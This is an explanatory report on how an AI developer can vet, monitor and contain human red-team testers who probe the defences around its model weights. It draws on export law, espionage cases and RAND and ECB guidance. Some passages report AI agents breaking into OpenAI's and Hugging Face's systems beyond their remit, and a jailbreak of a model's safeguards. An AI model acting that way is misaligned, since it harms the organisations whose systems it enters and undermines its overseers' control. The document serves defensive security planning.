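A developer can use most of guideline B. The other two guidelines fit less well because they measure loyalty to the United States, which a British tester working for a London firm doesn't owe. The developer needs to know whether the tester would keep its secrets from every government, including the tester's own.

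The developer should also be careful with the government's rule that any doubt counts against the applicant. Almost anyone with close family abroad raises some doubt, so a company that applied this rule strictly could end up rejecting people largely by national origin, which Title VII prohibits.

### Substantive contacts

US arms-export rules contain a test that looks more directly at what people do. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control defence items and the technical data that goes with them. Section 126.18, in eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, covers foreign companies that lawfully receive such items and employ people from third countries. The company can give those employees access to unclassified items without asking Washington each time if its own government has cleared them. Otherwise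 it must have them sign a non-disclosure agreement and screen them for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries, which include China. These contacts are:

- regular travel to the country
- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals
- continued allegiance to it
- business relationships with people from there
- a home there
- a salary or other continuing payments from there
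- anything else that suggests the person might pass the items on.

Under this rule, nationality alone doesn't bar anyone, but an employee with substantive contacts in the most restricted countries is presumed to be a risk unless the State Department decides otherwise.

A rule based on birthplace would reject a tester who left Beijing at the age of four and knows nobody there, but accept one from Ohio who flies to Shenzhen every month to advise a client. The contacts test would accept the first tester and reject the second.

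The test is still broad. "Continuing contact" with nationals could include a weekly call to a grandmother, and the rule doesn't define how much travel is "regular". A developer that borrows the test should set its own thresholds in advance and apply them to everyone on the team. ITAR also considers nationality, since a separate exemption in the same section requires no such screening for people who are nationals only of NATO or EU countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland.

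Section 126.18 doesn't authorise an American developer to show controlled data to a foreign tester, so the developer can use the test only as a model. Khawam and Schnabel recommend doing so in Just Security, with the depth of the check depending on access. Most AI company staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watchlists. Those who query unreleased models would also have their contacts reviewed, and the few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would get a stricter check. Security testers try to gain that kind of access, so the whole team should probably have at least the contacts review.

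### When showing something to a tester is an export

A company may need a licence to share controlled technology with a foreign tester, even one with no worrying ties. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian technology with military uses, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. A conversation or a look at a screen can be enough. US citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum don't count as foreign persons, so the rule doesn't apply to many testers born abroad. If the tester works from London, the release is an ordinary export.

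The developer has to work out what each tester will see.

| Material | Does the developer need a licence to show it to a foreign tester? |
|---|---|
| Network maps, guard routines, staff lists | Probably not, however useful they would be to a spy |
| Source code | Possibly, depending on what the code does and the tester's country |
| Model weights | Get legal advice, because the rule that covered them has changed |
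| A model's answers | Possibly, if an answer contains controlled technical information |
| Access to the model itself | Normally not, but the government required one for two models in June 2026 |

In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule created export category 4E091 for model weights, as the law firm Perkins Coie explained at the time. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule, and the Commerce Department has now formally repealed it, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). Before a developer treats its weights as uncontrolled, its lawyers should confirm that the repeal also removed 4E091.

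A model's answers are the hardest to classify because they don't exist until somebody asks for them. A tester who breaks into an internal model with few safeguards could ask it about weapons and receive export-controlled information. Khawam and Schnabel advise companies to log both the prompts to internal models and the answers, since an ordinary access log shows only who opened which file. The developer may not know in advance whether an answer will fall under the EAR or the stricter ITAR, and the State Department's policy is to deny ITAR licences for Chinese nationals. Khawam and Schnabel would therefore keep some employees away from work designed to produce weapons-related answers, but not from the models in general.

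Each EAR licence application covers one person and includes their CV. The tester can't access the controlled material while the application is pending, and the wait could take up much of an eight-week test. Exceptions let nationals of partner countries see some controlled technology without a licence, but Chinese nationals have no comparable exception. The quickest solution is usually to give that part of the test to someone who doesn't need a licence. Restricting the team to citizens would go further than export law requires and could break the law on citizenship discrimination.

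### Eighteen days in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to keep its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

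*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher told officials about a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards, that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

On June 26, the department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On June 30, it dropped the licence requirement for both models, explicitly including deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

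Before the order, the Commerce Department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as controlled technology, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers.

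Lifting the order didn't settle whether the government can issue another like it. The department's November rule on remote access concerns advanced chips in data centres, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It doesn't address a tester's access to a model.

Suppose a British operator from an outside firm had been halfway through a test at Anthropic on June 12. From that evening, the operator would have needed a licence to use either model, regardless of the vetting result. The June 26 exemption might not have helped, because it covered only employees of Anthropic and of listed partners.

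A developer should ask every tester for their citizenship and residence status before the test, and use the answers only for export compliance. It should also be able to cut off one tester's access to a model without stopping the other testers.

### Why foreign services look for former intelligence staff

Former intelligence operators know secrets, have friends who still handle them, and often advertise their experience online to find work. In April 2025 the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, the FBI and DCSA warned that foreign intelligence services, especially China's, were posing as consultancies, headhunters and think tanks to approach current and former government employees. Warning signs include unusually high pay for easy remote work, heavy flattery, and pressure to move the conversation to another app.

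The method can require few resources. Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean who pleaded guilty in 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of China, advertised jobs at a fake consulting company. US prosecutors said he received more than 400 CVs, about 90 percent from American military and government staff with security clearances. A former operator who joins a red team is an even better target, because the recruiter can ask about the team's clients as well as the old job.

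Other former operators have knowingly worked for a foreign government. In 2019 Reuters revealed Project Raven, in which former US intelligence staff helped the United Arab Emirates hack the devices of dissidents, journalists and rival governments. Three of the Americans, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, had left a US contractor for better-paid jobs at an Emirati company. The Justice Department said they continued this work without the required export licence, despite several warnings that they needed one.

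In September 2021 the three settled hacking and export charges. They agreed to pay about $1.7 million in total and accepted a lifetime ban on US security clearances. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if the three complied.

The Emirates are a US security partner, so a developer that asked only about China and Russia would have missed this work. Developers should ask former operators about every foreign government they have worked for since leaving, directly or through a company, and whether a US licence covered the work. Someone who did licensed work for an ally and says so shouldn't lose the job over it.

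Congress tightened the rules in 2022. People who leave certain sensitive intelligence jobs generally can't work for a foreign government, or a company it controls, for 30 months. For a few countries, including China and Russia, the ban is permanent. This should deter open recruitment like Project Raven's. It does less to deter recruitment through a fake consultancy, because the target believes the client is private.

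### Pressure from home and the cost of suspicion

Advocates of strict screening point out that some governments can pressure citizens who have no wish to spy. Lyons testified that Chinese citizens face prison under a 2017 intelligence law if they refuse to cooperate with their government, and that officials also use family pressure and exit bans, which stop people from leaving the country. He added that Chinese nationals are often the first victims of this system, and that many researchers who join talent programmes don't know the Chinese state is behind the programmes.

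His evidence makes it reasonable to ask about family in China. But the law covers more than a billion people and the intelligence services approach very few of them, so the law alone is almost no evidence about a particular tester.

Suppose 500 candidates have close family in a foreign country and two of them secretly work for its intelligence service. A check that catches both spies and wrongly flags one in ten of the others will flag about 52 people, of whom 50 are innocent. False alarms can outnumber correct flags in any imperfect check for something rare. A flag should therefore lead to more questions, not immediate rejection.

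Mistakes can do a lot of damage. US prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an MIT professor, in January 2021 with hiding ties to China in a grant application, and dropped the case a year later.

The AI industry also depends on immigrants. Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, and warn that treating them all as suspects would send talent to competitors, above all China. The share is probably lower at red-team firms that recruit from US agencies, which mostly hire citizens. But a red team needs only six people, so excluding one rare specialist could leave part of the developer's defences untested.

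Lyons also wants researchers under pressure to be able to report it and receive protection instead of prosecution. A developer can do something similar on a smaller scale by promising to pay testers in full if they report an approach and have to leave the test. Otherwise an honest tester who needs the money has a reason to keep quiet.

### One tester with mixed ties

Suppose Lin, one of the four operators on the invented team, came to California from Shanghai at age nine and later became a US citizen. She held a Top Secret clearance during her eight years in a military cyber unit and left 14 months ago for the red-team firm, which does no classified work.

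A tester lists two foreign ties on her disclosure form: a grandmother in Shanghai whom she calls every week, and a half share in a flat there worth $90,000. Her house and savings in the United States come to $700,000. When the interviewer asks about side income, she mentions three calls with a consultancy in Singapore that found her online eight months ago and paid her $4,500 in total. The first call was about trends in cloud security, and the last was about how AI companies detect intruders. She says she left the calls off the form because the work had finished.

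| Fact | Why it might matter | What reduces the concern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth in Shanghai | It doesn't by itself, and a US citizen needs no deemed-export licence | – | Ignore |
| Grandmother | Officials could threaten her | Lin disclosed her now and on her clearance form | Acceptable for an operator |
| Flat | The state could seize it | It is small compared with Lin's American assets | Acceptable |
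| Consultancy | Unknown client; questions about defences like the developer's; missing from the form | Lin brought it up when asked about income | Investigate |

Her old clearance doesn't help assess her contact with the consultancy, because automated monitoring should have stopped 45 days after she left the military, months before the first call.

With Lin's permission, the developer reads her emails with the consultancy and looks it up in Singapore's company register. The consultancy is nine months old and has one director, and the money came from an unrelated business in Hong Kong. When Lin writes to ask who the client was, nobody replies.

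The developer keeps her off the test. She may well have done nothing worse than believe a plausible stranger, but the stranger knows how to reach her, has already paid her, and has asked about exactly what the red team is about to learn. Limiting her to part of the network wouldn't solve this, because she could answer the stranger's last question if she learned of even one missed alarm.

The developer tells Lin the reason so that she can correct any mistake, suggests that she report the calls to the FBI, and offers to consider her for a later test if she can show that the client was genuine. It tells the firm only that it wants a different operator. It also checks whether it would have removed an operator from Ohio with no relatives abroad who had taken the same three calls. If not, it is removing Lin because of where she was born.

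## Limiting and recording what testers can reach during a test

Lin mentioned the Singapore consultancy only because the interviewer asked about side income. If she had lied, the developer would probably have found no evidence of the lie and put her on the team. The developer therefore has to plan the test as if one of the six testers might be working for someone else.

### Dividing the route to the weights

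A developer can split the test so that no tester sees a whole route to the model weights. On the invented team, one operator might try to get from the internet to an employee's laptop, a second from a laptop to the research network, and a third from that network to the servers that guard the weights. The fourth might look for ways to get data out of the building. The developer would give each operator the access they need to start.

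RAND's benchmarks call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each strong enough to hold if all the others fail. Testers examine each layer separately, and the failure of any one counts as a failure of the whole system. A developer could therefore divide the work by assigning each layer to a different tester.

Splitting the work among testers limits what each one could leak, though it doesn't make a leak any less likely. It works only if the testers also keep separate notes and don't compare their work in private, which the developer can't enforce.

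Division also makes the test worse, because attackers combine weaknesses. Suppose each of the four operators finds five weaknesses. The 20 findings make 190 possible pairs, 150 of which combine findings from different operators. Most pairs would be harmless, but no operator could spot a dangerous one among those 150. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets rules for attack tests on financial firms, similarly contrasts these tests with conventional penetration tests, which often examine one system in isolation and so don't show how an attack on the whole organisation would unfold.

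Minor flaws matter more in combination. In *The Defender's Window* (August 2026), OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman described asking an AI model to check his simple personal website. The model found 13 issues in about 15 minutes. Many probably weren't exploitable on their own, but he could imagine an attacker chaining them with other flaws.

### Who should see all the findings

Someone therefore has to see everything. This should be a senior security engineer at the developer who already knows where the weights are and how the company guards them, because showing the findings to this engineer would add less risk of betrayal than showing them to an outsider. The engineer shouldn't run the team that watches for intruders, because that team mustn't know about a covert test and its manager might play down what it missed. A deputy needs the same access in case the engineer is ill.

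The engineer may be worse than the testers at seeing how a state would combine the findings. A developer whose staff lack that experience could bring the red team's lead into its office for the last week to go through the combined findings with the engineer, so that only one outsider would know the whole route instead of six.

### A target that isn't the real weights

The testers' target can be a file like the decoy weights RAND suggests for catching intruders. It should contain random numbers but be as large as the real weights, so that the test shows whether anyone can move that much data out unnoticed. A tester can then demonstrate a theft without taking anything valuable. RAND notes that many experts consider such traps ineffective, but that matters less here because the developer can tell the testers to look for the file.

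Stand-ins also help at SL4, where RAND bars third parties from the weights and the protected systems around them but wants a team to start from the server that stores the weights and look for ways to get information out. Outsiders can do this only on a stand-in, which may lack a mistake that makes the real server vulnerable. The developer's own staff should therefore repeat the most important attempts on the real system. RAND also recommends installing software there that continually tries to copy itself out, which requires no outsiders.

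Testers may still come across real model weights, like the forgotten backup in week five. The contract should require them to leave the file unopened and phone the control team, the few people at the developer who know about the test and can stop it.

### Laptops and logs

RAND's SL3 benchmark bars from the company's network any device that doesn't meet its security policies, which would probably exclude testers' own laptops, which carry hacking tools. The developer can instead issue laptops, check the firm's tools before installing them, and take the laptops back after the test, which also keeps the findings off the firm's systems. The firm may not want to show its tools to a client, so the developer might have to agree to let only one engineer inspect them.

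The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would restrict testers further by allowing only tested and cryptographically signed code to run in the isolated systems that hold the weights. Testers would need approval for each tool before using it there, and couldn't rewrite one on the spot if it failed.

A tester can still photograph a screen. RAND's SL4 bans phones near the weights, and the developer could also ban them in the testers' workroom, although the social-engineering specialist needs one for the job.

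The laptops should record every command, file and connection, and send the records to a store that testers can't alter. RAND calls for uneditable records of sensitive activity from SL2 upwards. At SL4, it calls for hardware to enforce this, such as a one-way data link.

Testers should keep their own log too. The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes guidance for attack tests on financial firms, and the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) asks testers to report:

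- what they compromised and how they got there
- which goals they reached and missed
- any departure from the plan
- any help they received.

The developer can compare the tester's log with its own records every day. If a folder was opened on a laptop but isn't in the log, somebody should ask why before the tester goes home.

In a covert test, the control team has to do this comparison, because the usual defenders can't do it without learning about the test. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) puts the expected workload of an ordinary member at 8 to 16 hours a week during the attack phase. Six testers working 40 hours a week each produce 240 hours of activity, so a member who spent all 16 hours watching it would see less than 7 percent. The team therefore needs software to select which activity to review.

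Privacy law may limit the monitoring of testers. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such monitoring is feasible in states with strict rules, such as California and Illinois.

### Two people for the most sensitive steps

The SL5 draft requires two people to authorise any operation on the weights, and at least one must be a custodian at SenL-5, the top sensitivity level. A developer can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person's part works alone.

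The draft also restricts access to the "Red Zones", the hardened areas that house protected systems. Anyone below SenL-5, even an employee at SenL-4, needs a SenL-5 escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

Nobody on the invented team holds SenL-5, so no tester could work alone in a Red Zone, regardless of the vetting results. On a plain reading of the draft, one tester's eight-hour visit would occupy two custodians all day.

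A developer could extend the two-person rule to other risky steps in a test, such as using the account of someone who can copy the weights. The second person should work for the developer, because two testers from the same firm may be friends and a single hack of the firm could compromise both. Thiergart and colleagues repeat NIST's advice to consider rotating the people who give approval, which makes collusion harder.

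A colleague may also notice behaviour that a log can't capture. RAND cites a US Defense Department study in which people had noticed something worrying before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, though they may have noticed it only after the theft.

Sometimes the developer wants to test the two-person rule itself. A tester must then try to get around it alone, using a stand-in file. The control team should approve the attempt by phone, so the approval doesn't pass through the system under test.

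### Who can stop the test

The ECB wants the control team to be as small as possible. Its lead needs a back-up, direct access to senior management and authority over the whole test. A top executive usually joins to settle urgent questions in confidence. The team works separately from the testers and the defenders, but needs a way to learn what the defenders are doing.

Defenders who detect the testers will probably treat them as real attackers. The ECB wants the lead to let the defenders respond, because the test partly measures their response. It wants the lead to pause the test if, for example, the defenders are about to shut down critical servers or someone files a police report. At an AI developer, the lead might also step in before anyone stops an expensive training run.

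The lead should also pause the test if the developer's records show activity that matches no tester's log. The activity could come from a careless tester, a tester with a second employer, or a real intruder unconnected to the test. A pause is useful only if it takes effect quickly, so the lead should be able to disable all the testers' laptops and accounts at once.

The ECB estimates that leading a control team takes 10 to 30 hours a week during an attack phase of 14 to 15 weeks. With preparation, intelligence gathering and closure, the whole process takes more than a year.

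At financial firms, a test manager from the supervising authority approves the control team's membership. An AI developer running a voluntary test has no such official, so it could ask a board member from outside the security department to review the team's decisions.

### Covert tests and open reviews

Some tests depend on surprise, and a tester with an escort can't work covertly. The European Commission wants tests of financial firms to be covert because security staff who know about a test are likely to be more alert than usual. Logging, issued laptops and stand-in files can stay hidden from the defenders, but they still make the test less realistic. So does requiring testers to get permission before a risky step, since a state's hackers wouldn't ask for it.

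The developer can decide question by question whether it needs secrecy.

| What the developer wants to know | Kind of test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Would the defenders notice an intruder, and how soon? | Covert | People who expect a test look harder |
| Would guards or staff let a stranger in? | Covert, outside the most secure areas | An escort would give the tester away |
| Does the design leave a route to the weights unguarded? | Open | Testers can look for it in documents and code |
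| Could one person get round the two-person rule? | Open, with a stand-in file and a custodian watching | A technical lock should hold even when everyone expects the attempt |
| Could anyone move a file that large off the network? | Open, with a stand-in file | Limits on outgoing data don't depend on surprise |
| Would managers make good decisions during a theft? | Open, as a discussion exercise | They can work through an invented attack |

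Open reviews can answer most of the questions about the weights, so the developer can keep the covert part small, perhaps with two testers who work only in ordinary offices and networks. Even this may not fit into eight weeks, since the European Commission wants at least 12 for the active phase of a full covert test. The control team can save time with what the regulation calls "leg-ups", such as giving testers access to an internal network if they can't get in on their own.

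For financial firms, by contrast, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) treats joint work by testers and defenders during the attack phase as a last resort, which the control team must propose and the test manager must accept. A developer that is more worried about what its testers learn has good reason to use open reviews more often. But it should still run some covert tests, because a state may spend months inside a network and an open review can't show whether anyone would notice.

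### Replacing some testers with AI agents

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can now do part of a red team's work inside a developer's own systems. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes how the company used its models to find, confirm and fix weaknesses in more than 100 service areas. The agents reproduced 19.5 percent of the findings in running software, and the false-positive rate after that step was 0.81 percent. These figures don't measure how many weaknesses the agents missed.

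Brockman wrote that OpenAI also uses AI to search continuously for attack paths through its systems. Similar searches could reduce the extra work that dividing a test creates. An agent on the developer's own machines could examine all 190 pairs of findings, and the security engineer would check only the few pairs that looked dangerous.

The Next Web (2026) reported that intelligence agencies had run Anthropic's Mythos model against their own classified systems and found weaknesses within hours. The report relies on a single unnamed official, who did not claim the model had exploited the weaknesses that quickly.

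None of this evidence shows that agents reduce the number of people who learn a company's weaknesses. OpenAI's security drive involved more than 250 people, far more than any red team, although most were presumably employees who already knew some of the systems. Agents also can't walk past a guard, and a developer that tests itself with its own model loses the independent view that RAND wants from an outside team. A reasonable first step would be to have agents review code and settings and keep people for deception, physical entry and the final covert test. If that reduced the hypothetical team from six testers to four, the chance of at least one leak would fall from 11 to 8 percent, using the earlier assumption that each tester has a 2 percent chance of leaking.

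A developer should give its testing agents a stand-in target, temporary accounts and an off switch, as it would a human tester. Brockman described an incident in which a group of AI agents broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure and then into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He acknowledged that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned or compromised model as a kind of insider threat, though their draft doesn't yet include specific defences against it.

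OpenAI runs its agents in isolated environments that it discards after each run, but it keeps what they learn about its systems in shared files for later runs to use. Anyone who stole all of those files could learn as much as they would from a recruited team lead. Only the security engineer and the deputy should be able to read the whole set.

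## Handling findings, tools and knowledge after the test

After the six testers finish the eight-week test, their backdoors still let people in, the passwords they captured still open accounts, and their notes explain how to use both. NIST's 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* warns that an adversary could use such records as "a blueprint and roadmap" for an attack.

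The developer should list everything that remains before anyone starts deleting, because it can't check the removal of something it doesn't know about.

### What remains on the last day

| What remains | Who should hold it | For how long | How to check that it is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final report | The developer's senior security engineer and the deputy | The full version until the repairs pass a retest, then one without technical details | Access records for the full version |
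| Notes, screenshots and chat logs | The developer | Until the report is final and nobody disputes what happened | A search of the firm's email, chat and file storage |
| Captured passwords and keys | Nobody | Hours | The old ones no longer work |
| Tools written for this test | The developer | Until the repairs pass a retest | A search of the firm's code storage |
| Backdoors, test accounts and building passes | Nobody | Until the last day | Somebody who didn't set them up looks for them |
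| The developer's backups from the test period | The staff who run its backups | Until their normal expiry date | A trial restore and a search for the testers' software |
| What the testers remember | The testers | Years | No check exists |

Backups are easy to overlook. If a backdoor was running on a server in week six, that night's backup contains it, and an engineer who restores the server from that backup three months later will reinstall the backdoor. The European Commission requires testers of financial firms to have a procedure for this.

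The firm will want to keep the general hacking tools it uses for every client. A program that a tester wrote to get past the developer's own access software is more dangerous to the developer, because it is a finding that anyone can run. The contract should give the developer ownership of that program and bar the firm from keeping a copy, which could be stolen, as when state hackers took the security company FireEye's red-team tools in 2020.

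A firm's standard terms may let it keep records for years. Bulletproof, a British testing firm, says in its *Schedules of Processing* that it keeps its logs for six months and its report on one type of test for six years, which is 39 times as long as the eight-week job.

The *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sets for firms testing government systems, lets a firm either erase the test data once the client has received the report or move it to a secure internal store for as long as regulations and laws require. Firms must also reserve the right to give the NCSC a copy of the report. A private developer should check that its own contract does not include this clause.

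The European Commission requires secure disposal of test data but sets no deadline. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* sets no deletion date either, and leaves minimum security and confidentiality requirements to the contract. NIST advises organisations without a retention rule to put one in the test plan. It also notes that some clients bar outside testers from accessing any of the data after the testers submit the final report. This rule would suit an AI developer well.

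### Closing the test

The testers should remove their backdoors before the developer changes any passwords. Otherwise, whoever controls a backdoor might capture the new ones. The European Commission also wants testers to shut down the servers they used to control their software, and to use "kill switches" that stop the software from running after a set date or outside the agreed systems.

The developer then disables the testers' accounts and changes every password and key they captured. Testers should supply a list of these, but a tester working for someone else could leave one account off it, so the developer should also check its own records from the testers' laptops. Changing a password doesn't always end open sessions, so the developer has to cancel those separately. If the testers got into a system that stores everyone's credentials, the developer should assume all those credentials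 are exposed.

Somebody other than the testers must check the clean-up, and NCSC makes the client responsible for this. After a covert test, the developer can tell its defenders about it so they can help. If the testers report removing 14 backdoors and the laptop records show 15, the defenders should treat the unreported one as a real intrusion until they can explain it.

If the developer issued the laptops, the handover consists mostly of taking them back. But the report is written after the test, and its writer needs the notes. Testers of EU financial firms have up to four weeks after the attack phase to submit their report, while the Bank of England generally expects a draft within two. Most of the testers don't need the notes during this period, so the developer should give access only to the writer and the team lead.

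Whoever writes the report should do so on the developer's systems. NCSC forbids testers to take sensitive data off a client's network unless it will form part of the report, and it bars passwords and personal information from the report. At an AI developer, that exception would allow the most sensitive document, the report, to leave the network.

### Fixing the worst weaknesses before the report circulates

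Under NIST's guidance, testers report critical weaknesses as soon as they find them, so repairs can begin during the test. The Bank of England says that supervisors may follow a financial firm's repairs for six to 12 months or longer, so the developer can't keep the report locked away until every repair is complete. The developer should start with weaknesses that complete a route to the model weights, especially any that several routes share. If three routes all pass through one badly configured server, fixing that server blocks all three.

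Each engineer gets only the findings they have to fix. Executives and board members need to know how far the testers got, what the developer will do about it and when, but they don't need server names. The Bank of England tells financial firms to remove network addresses, system names and configuration details before they send reports to the regulator. It also tells them to use a code name for the test, so that a stray email doesn't identify the company.

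The European Commission requires every finding to have a repair plan that gives the root cause, the people responsible, the expected completion date and the risk of doing nothing. An AI developer could use the same format. If the developer accepts a weakness because repair would be too expensive, the testers' knowledge of it will stay current, so a senior executive should sign that decision.

Repairs also need to be tested. The security staff responsible for them can sign a list of what they did, which NIST says is cheaper but riskier than a technical check. NIST also says that a retest verifies a repair only if it repeats the original test exactly. The developer's staff can repeat the test from the recorded commands, without inviting the red team back.

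One part of the European procedure would give outsiders more than an AI developer may want to share. The defenders write a report listing the attack steps they detected and the matching log entries, and the control team must pass it to the testers, who can then work out everything the defenders missed. Both sides then replay the attack, and the testers can give better advice because they know which alarms worked. A developer can get most of this benefit by inviting only the testers' team lead to the replay, holding it at the developer's own office, and letting nobody take away a copy of the report.

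### What a deletion certificate doesn't prove

Even if the testers worked on the developer's laptops, the firm probably has some of the findings in its email or chat, on an employee's phone, or on the servers it rented for fake login pages. The contract should require the firm to delete every copy and sign a certificate listing what it erased, how and when.

Ordinary deletion leaves data that software can recover. NIST uses "clearing" for wiping a drive so that ordinary software can't recover the data, and "purging" for wiping it so that even a laboratory shouldn't be able to. A developer worried about states recovering its data should require purging or physical destruction. Six laptops cost little compared with an eight-week test, so the simplest choice is to shred their drives.

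A firm may instead encrypt its files and destroy the key. BitRaser, which sells data-erasure software, warns that this may not be suitable if someone has backed up the key or stored it elsewhere. The firm could truthfully certify that it destroyed its own copy of the key while a cloud provider still had another.

A deletion certificate can't show that nobody copied the files, photographed a screen or broke into the server before the deletion. It covers only the copies the signer knew about. It is still worth having, because it makes somebody at the firm look for the copies and strengthens the developer's legal case if the statement proves false.

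NIST recommends that a qualified person from the client check the deletion. The firm can't let that person browse freely, since its servers also hold other clients' secrets. As a compromise, the firm's administrator can search for the test's code name, the developer's server names and a few distinctive phrases from the report while the developer's representative watches. The search should include backups. It will miss renamed images and encrypted files, so it is much better at finding files left behind by carelessness than files someone kept in order to steal them.

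The firm has a fair reason to keep some evidence, because the logs may be its only defence if the developer later blames it for a crashed server. The developer can keep the logs and give the firm a "hash", a short code that is calculated from the log file and changes if anyone alters the file. The hash reveals nothing about the network, but it lets the firm check that the developer hasn't edited the logs. The contract should guarantee the firm access to the logs in a dispute.

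Deletion must stop if someone has reported wrongdoing or an investigation has begun, because the files may be evidence. The developer's lawyers should then take custody of them.

### The HackerOne case

HackerOne runs a platform on which independent researchers report software flaws to companies in return for payments called bounties. In 2022 it discovered that one of its employees had taken these reports and tried to collect more bounties for them. The employee's job was to assess incoming reports for several customers, so reading them was routine.

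On June 22, a customer asked HackerOne to look into a report sent outside the platform. The sender had used intimidating language, and the flaw resembled one already on file, according to the company's account quoted in Slashdot's *How Bug Bounty Platform HackerOne Handled Its Own 'Internal Threat' Actor* (2022). The Stack (2022) reported that the customer doubted this was a coincidence, although researchers often find the same flaw independently.

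HackerOne used its access logs to identify the employee and cut off their access in under 24 hours, according to The Hacker News' *HackerOne Bug Bounty* (2022). It also locked the employee's laptop remotely, and a payment trail linked the employee to a fake account on the platform, according to Malwarebytes' *HackerOne insider fired for trying to claim other people's bounties* (2022). HackerOne fired the employee on June 30 and made the case public the next day.

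The response was fast, but the 24 hours began with the customer's complaint, 79 days after the employee gained access to reports on April 4. By then the employee had contacted seven customers. The company learned of the theft because the employee wrote to the victims and asked for money. A foreign intelligence service that bought a red team's findings would have no reason to contact the developer.

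The logs might also be less useful after a red-team test, when several people have good reason to open the same report. The developer could give each reader a copy that names a different fictitious server, and set an alarm on each name. If anyone tries to connect to one of these servers, the developer learns that the findings have leaked and whose copy they came from. The security engineer must know which servers are fictitious, so that nobody tries to repair them.

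### Limiting the use of what testers remember

A confidentiality agreement costs little and can cover everything a tester learned. It should include what testers saw and worked out for themselves, as well as documents. Each tester should sign one personally, because a contract with the firm alone may leave the developer able to sue only the firm. Commercial agreements often expire after a few years, which is too soon for information such as the layout of a data centre, so the duty of confidentiality should last until the information is public or useless.

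These agreements mainly prevent indiscretion, such as a conference talk about a thinly disguised client. A tester who sells secrets to a foreign state already risks prison, so the threat of a lawsuit adds little. But an agreement can help an honest tester recognise a recruiter if it requires testers to report any offer of money for information about the developer's security.

Limits on a tester's next job face more legal obstacles. California voids nearly all agreements that stop people from working for a competitor, even those signed in another state, and since 2024 it has barred employers from putting such terms in employment contracts. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban these agreements nationally, but a Texas court struck down its rule in 2024, so the law still varies by state. English courts enforce such limits only if they are reasonable and protect a legitimate interest. The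 post-employment restrictions that Thiergart and colleagues propose for weight custodians would therefore need different wording in different places.

A job ban also does little against espionage, because a foreign intelligence service can pay a tester without employing them. The developer could instead require testers, perhaps for a year, to report any new work for a foreign government or a rival developer. This is less restrictive and probably more useful, though a lawyer should still check it.

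The developer may also want to stop the firm from testing a rival at the same time. A tester who works for two developers could mix up their secrets, and one hacked laptop could expose both companies. California courts judge such restrictions between businesses by whether they are reasonable, under a 2020 state supreme court decision, *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen*. A ban on the whole firm for several years would be hard to justify. It would also make good testers scarcer and deprive them of experience the developer wants them to have. A narrower term could keep the same six people off a rival's test until, say, six months after this one, while their colleagues could work on it with separate files.

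None of these terms may stop a tester from lawfully reporting wrongdoing. US securities rules prohibit companies from using a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from reporting a possible violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission, such as a developer assuring investors that its weights are secure when it knows they are not. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. In the EU, the 2019 whistleblower directive covers contractors' staff, and they can't sign away its protection.

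The contract should state these rights plainly and shouldn't require testers to warn the developer before contacting an authority. It should also specify who tells a software company about a flaw the testers found in its product. If everyone treats the flaw as the developer's secret, other users of the product remain exposed.

### Making the knowledge go out of date

Changing the defences makes what testers remember less useful, even if a tester has already sold it. The developer can start with cheap, quick changes, and shouldn't tell the testers about any of the changes it makes.

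| What the testers remember | What the developer can change | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Which files and servers are decoys | Move them and add new ones | Days |
| Which attacks raised no alarm | Add new alarm rules | Days to months |
| When guards patrol | Randomise the times | Weeks |
| Routes to the weights | Repair the weaknesses and separate the networks further | Months |
| Who can copy the weights | Require a second person's approval, so that bribing one isn't enough | Months |
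| Buildings and hardware | Add sensors now; change the rest at the next rebuild | Years |

The times are rough guesses for a company that prioritizes this work. Replacing the staff who can copy the weights would be unfair and impractical, so the developer has to make each of them less useful to a spy.

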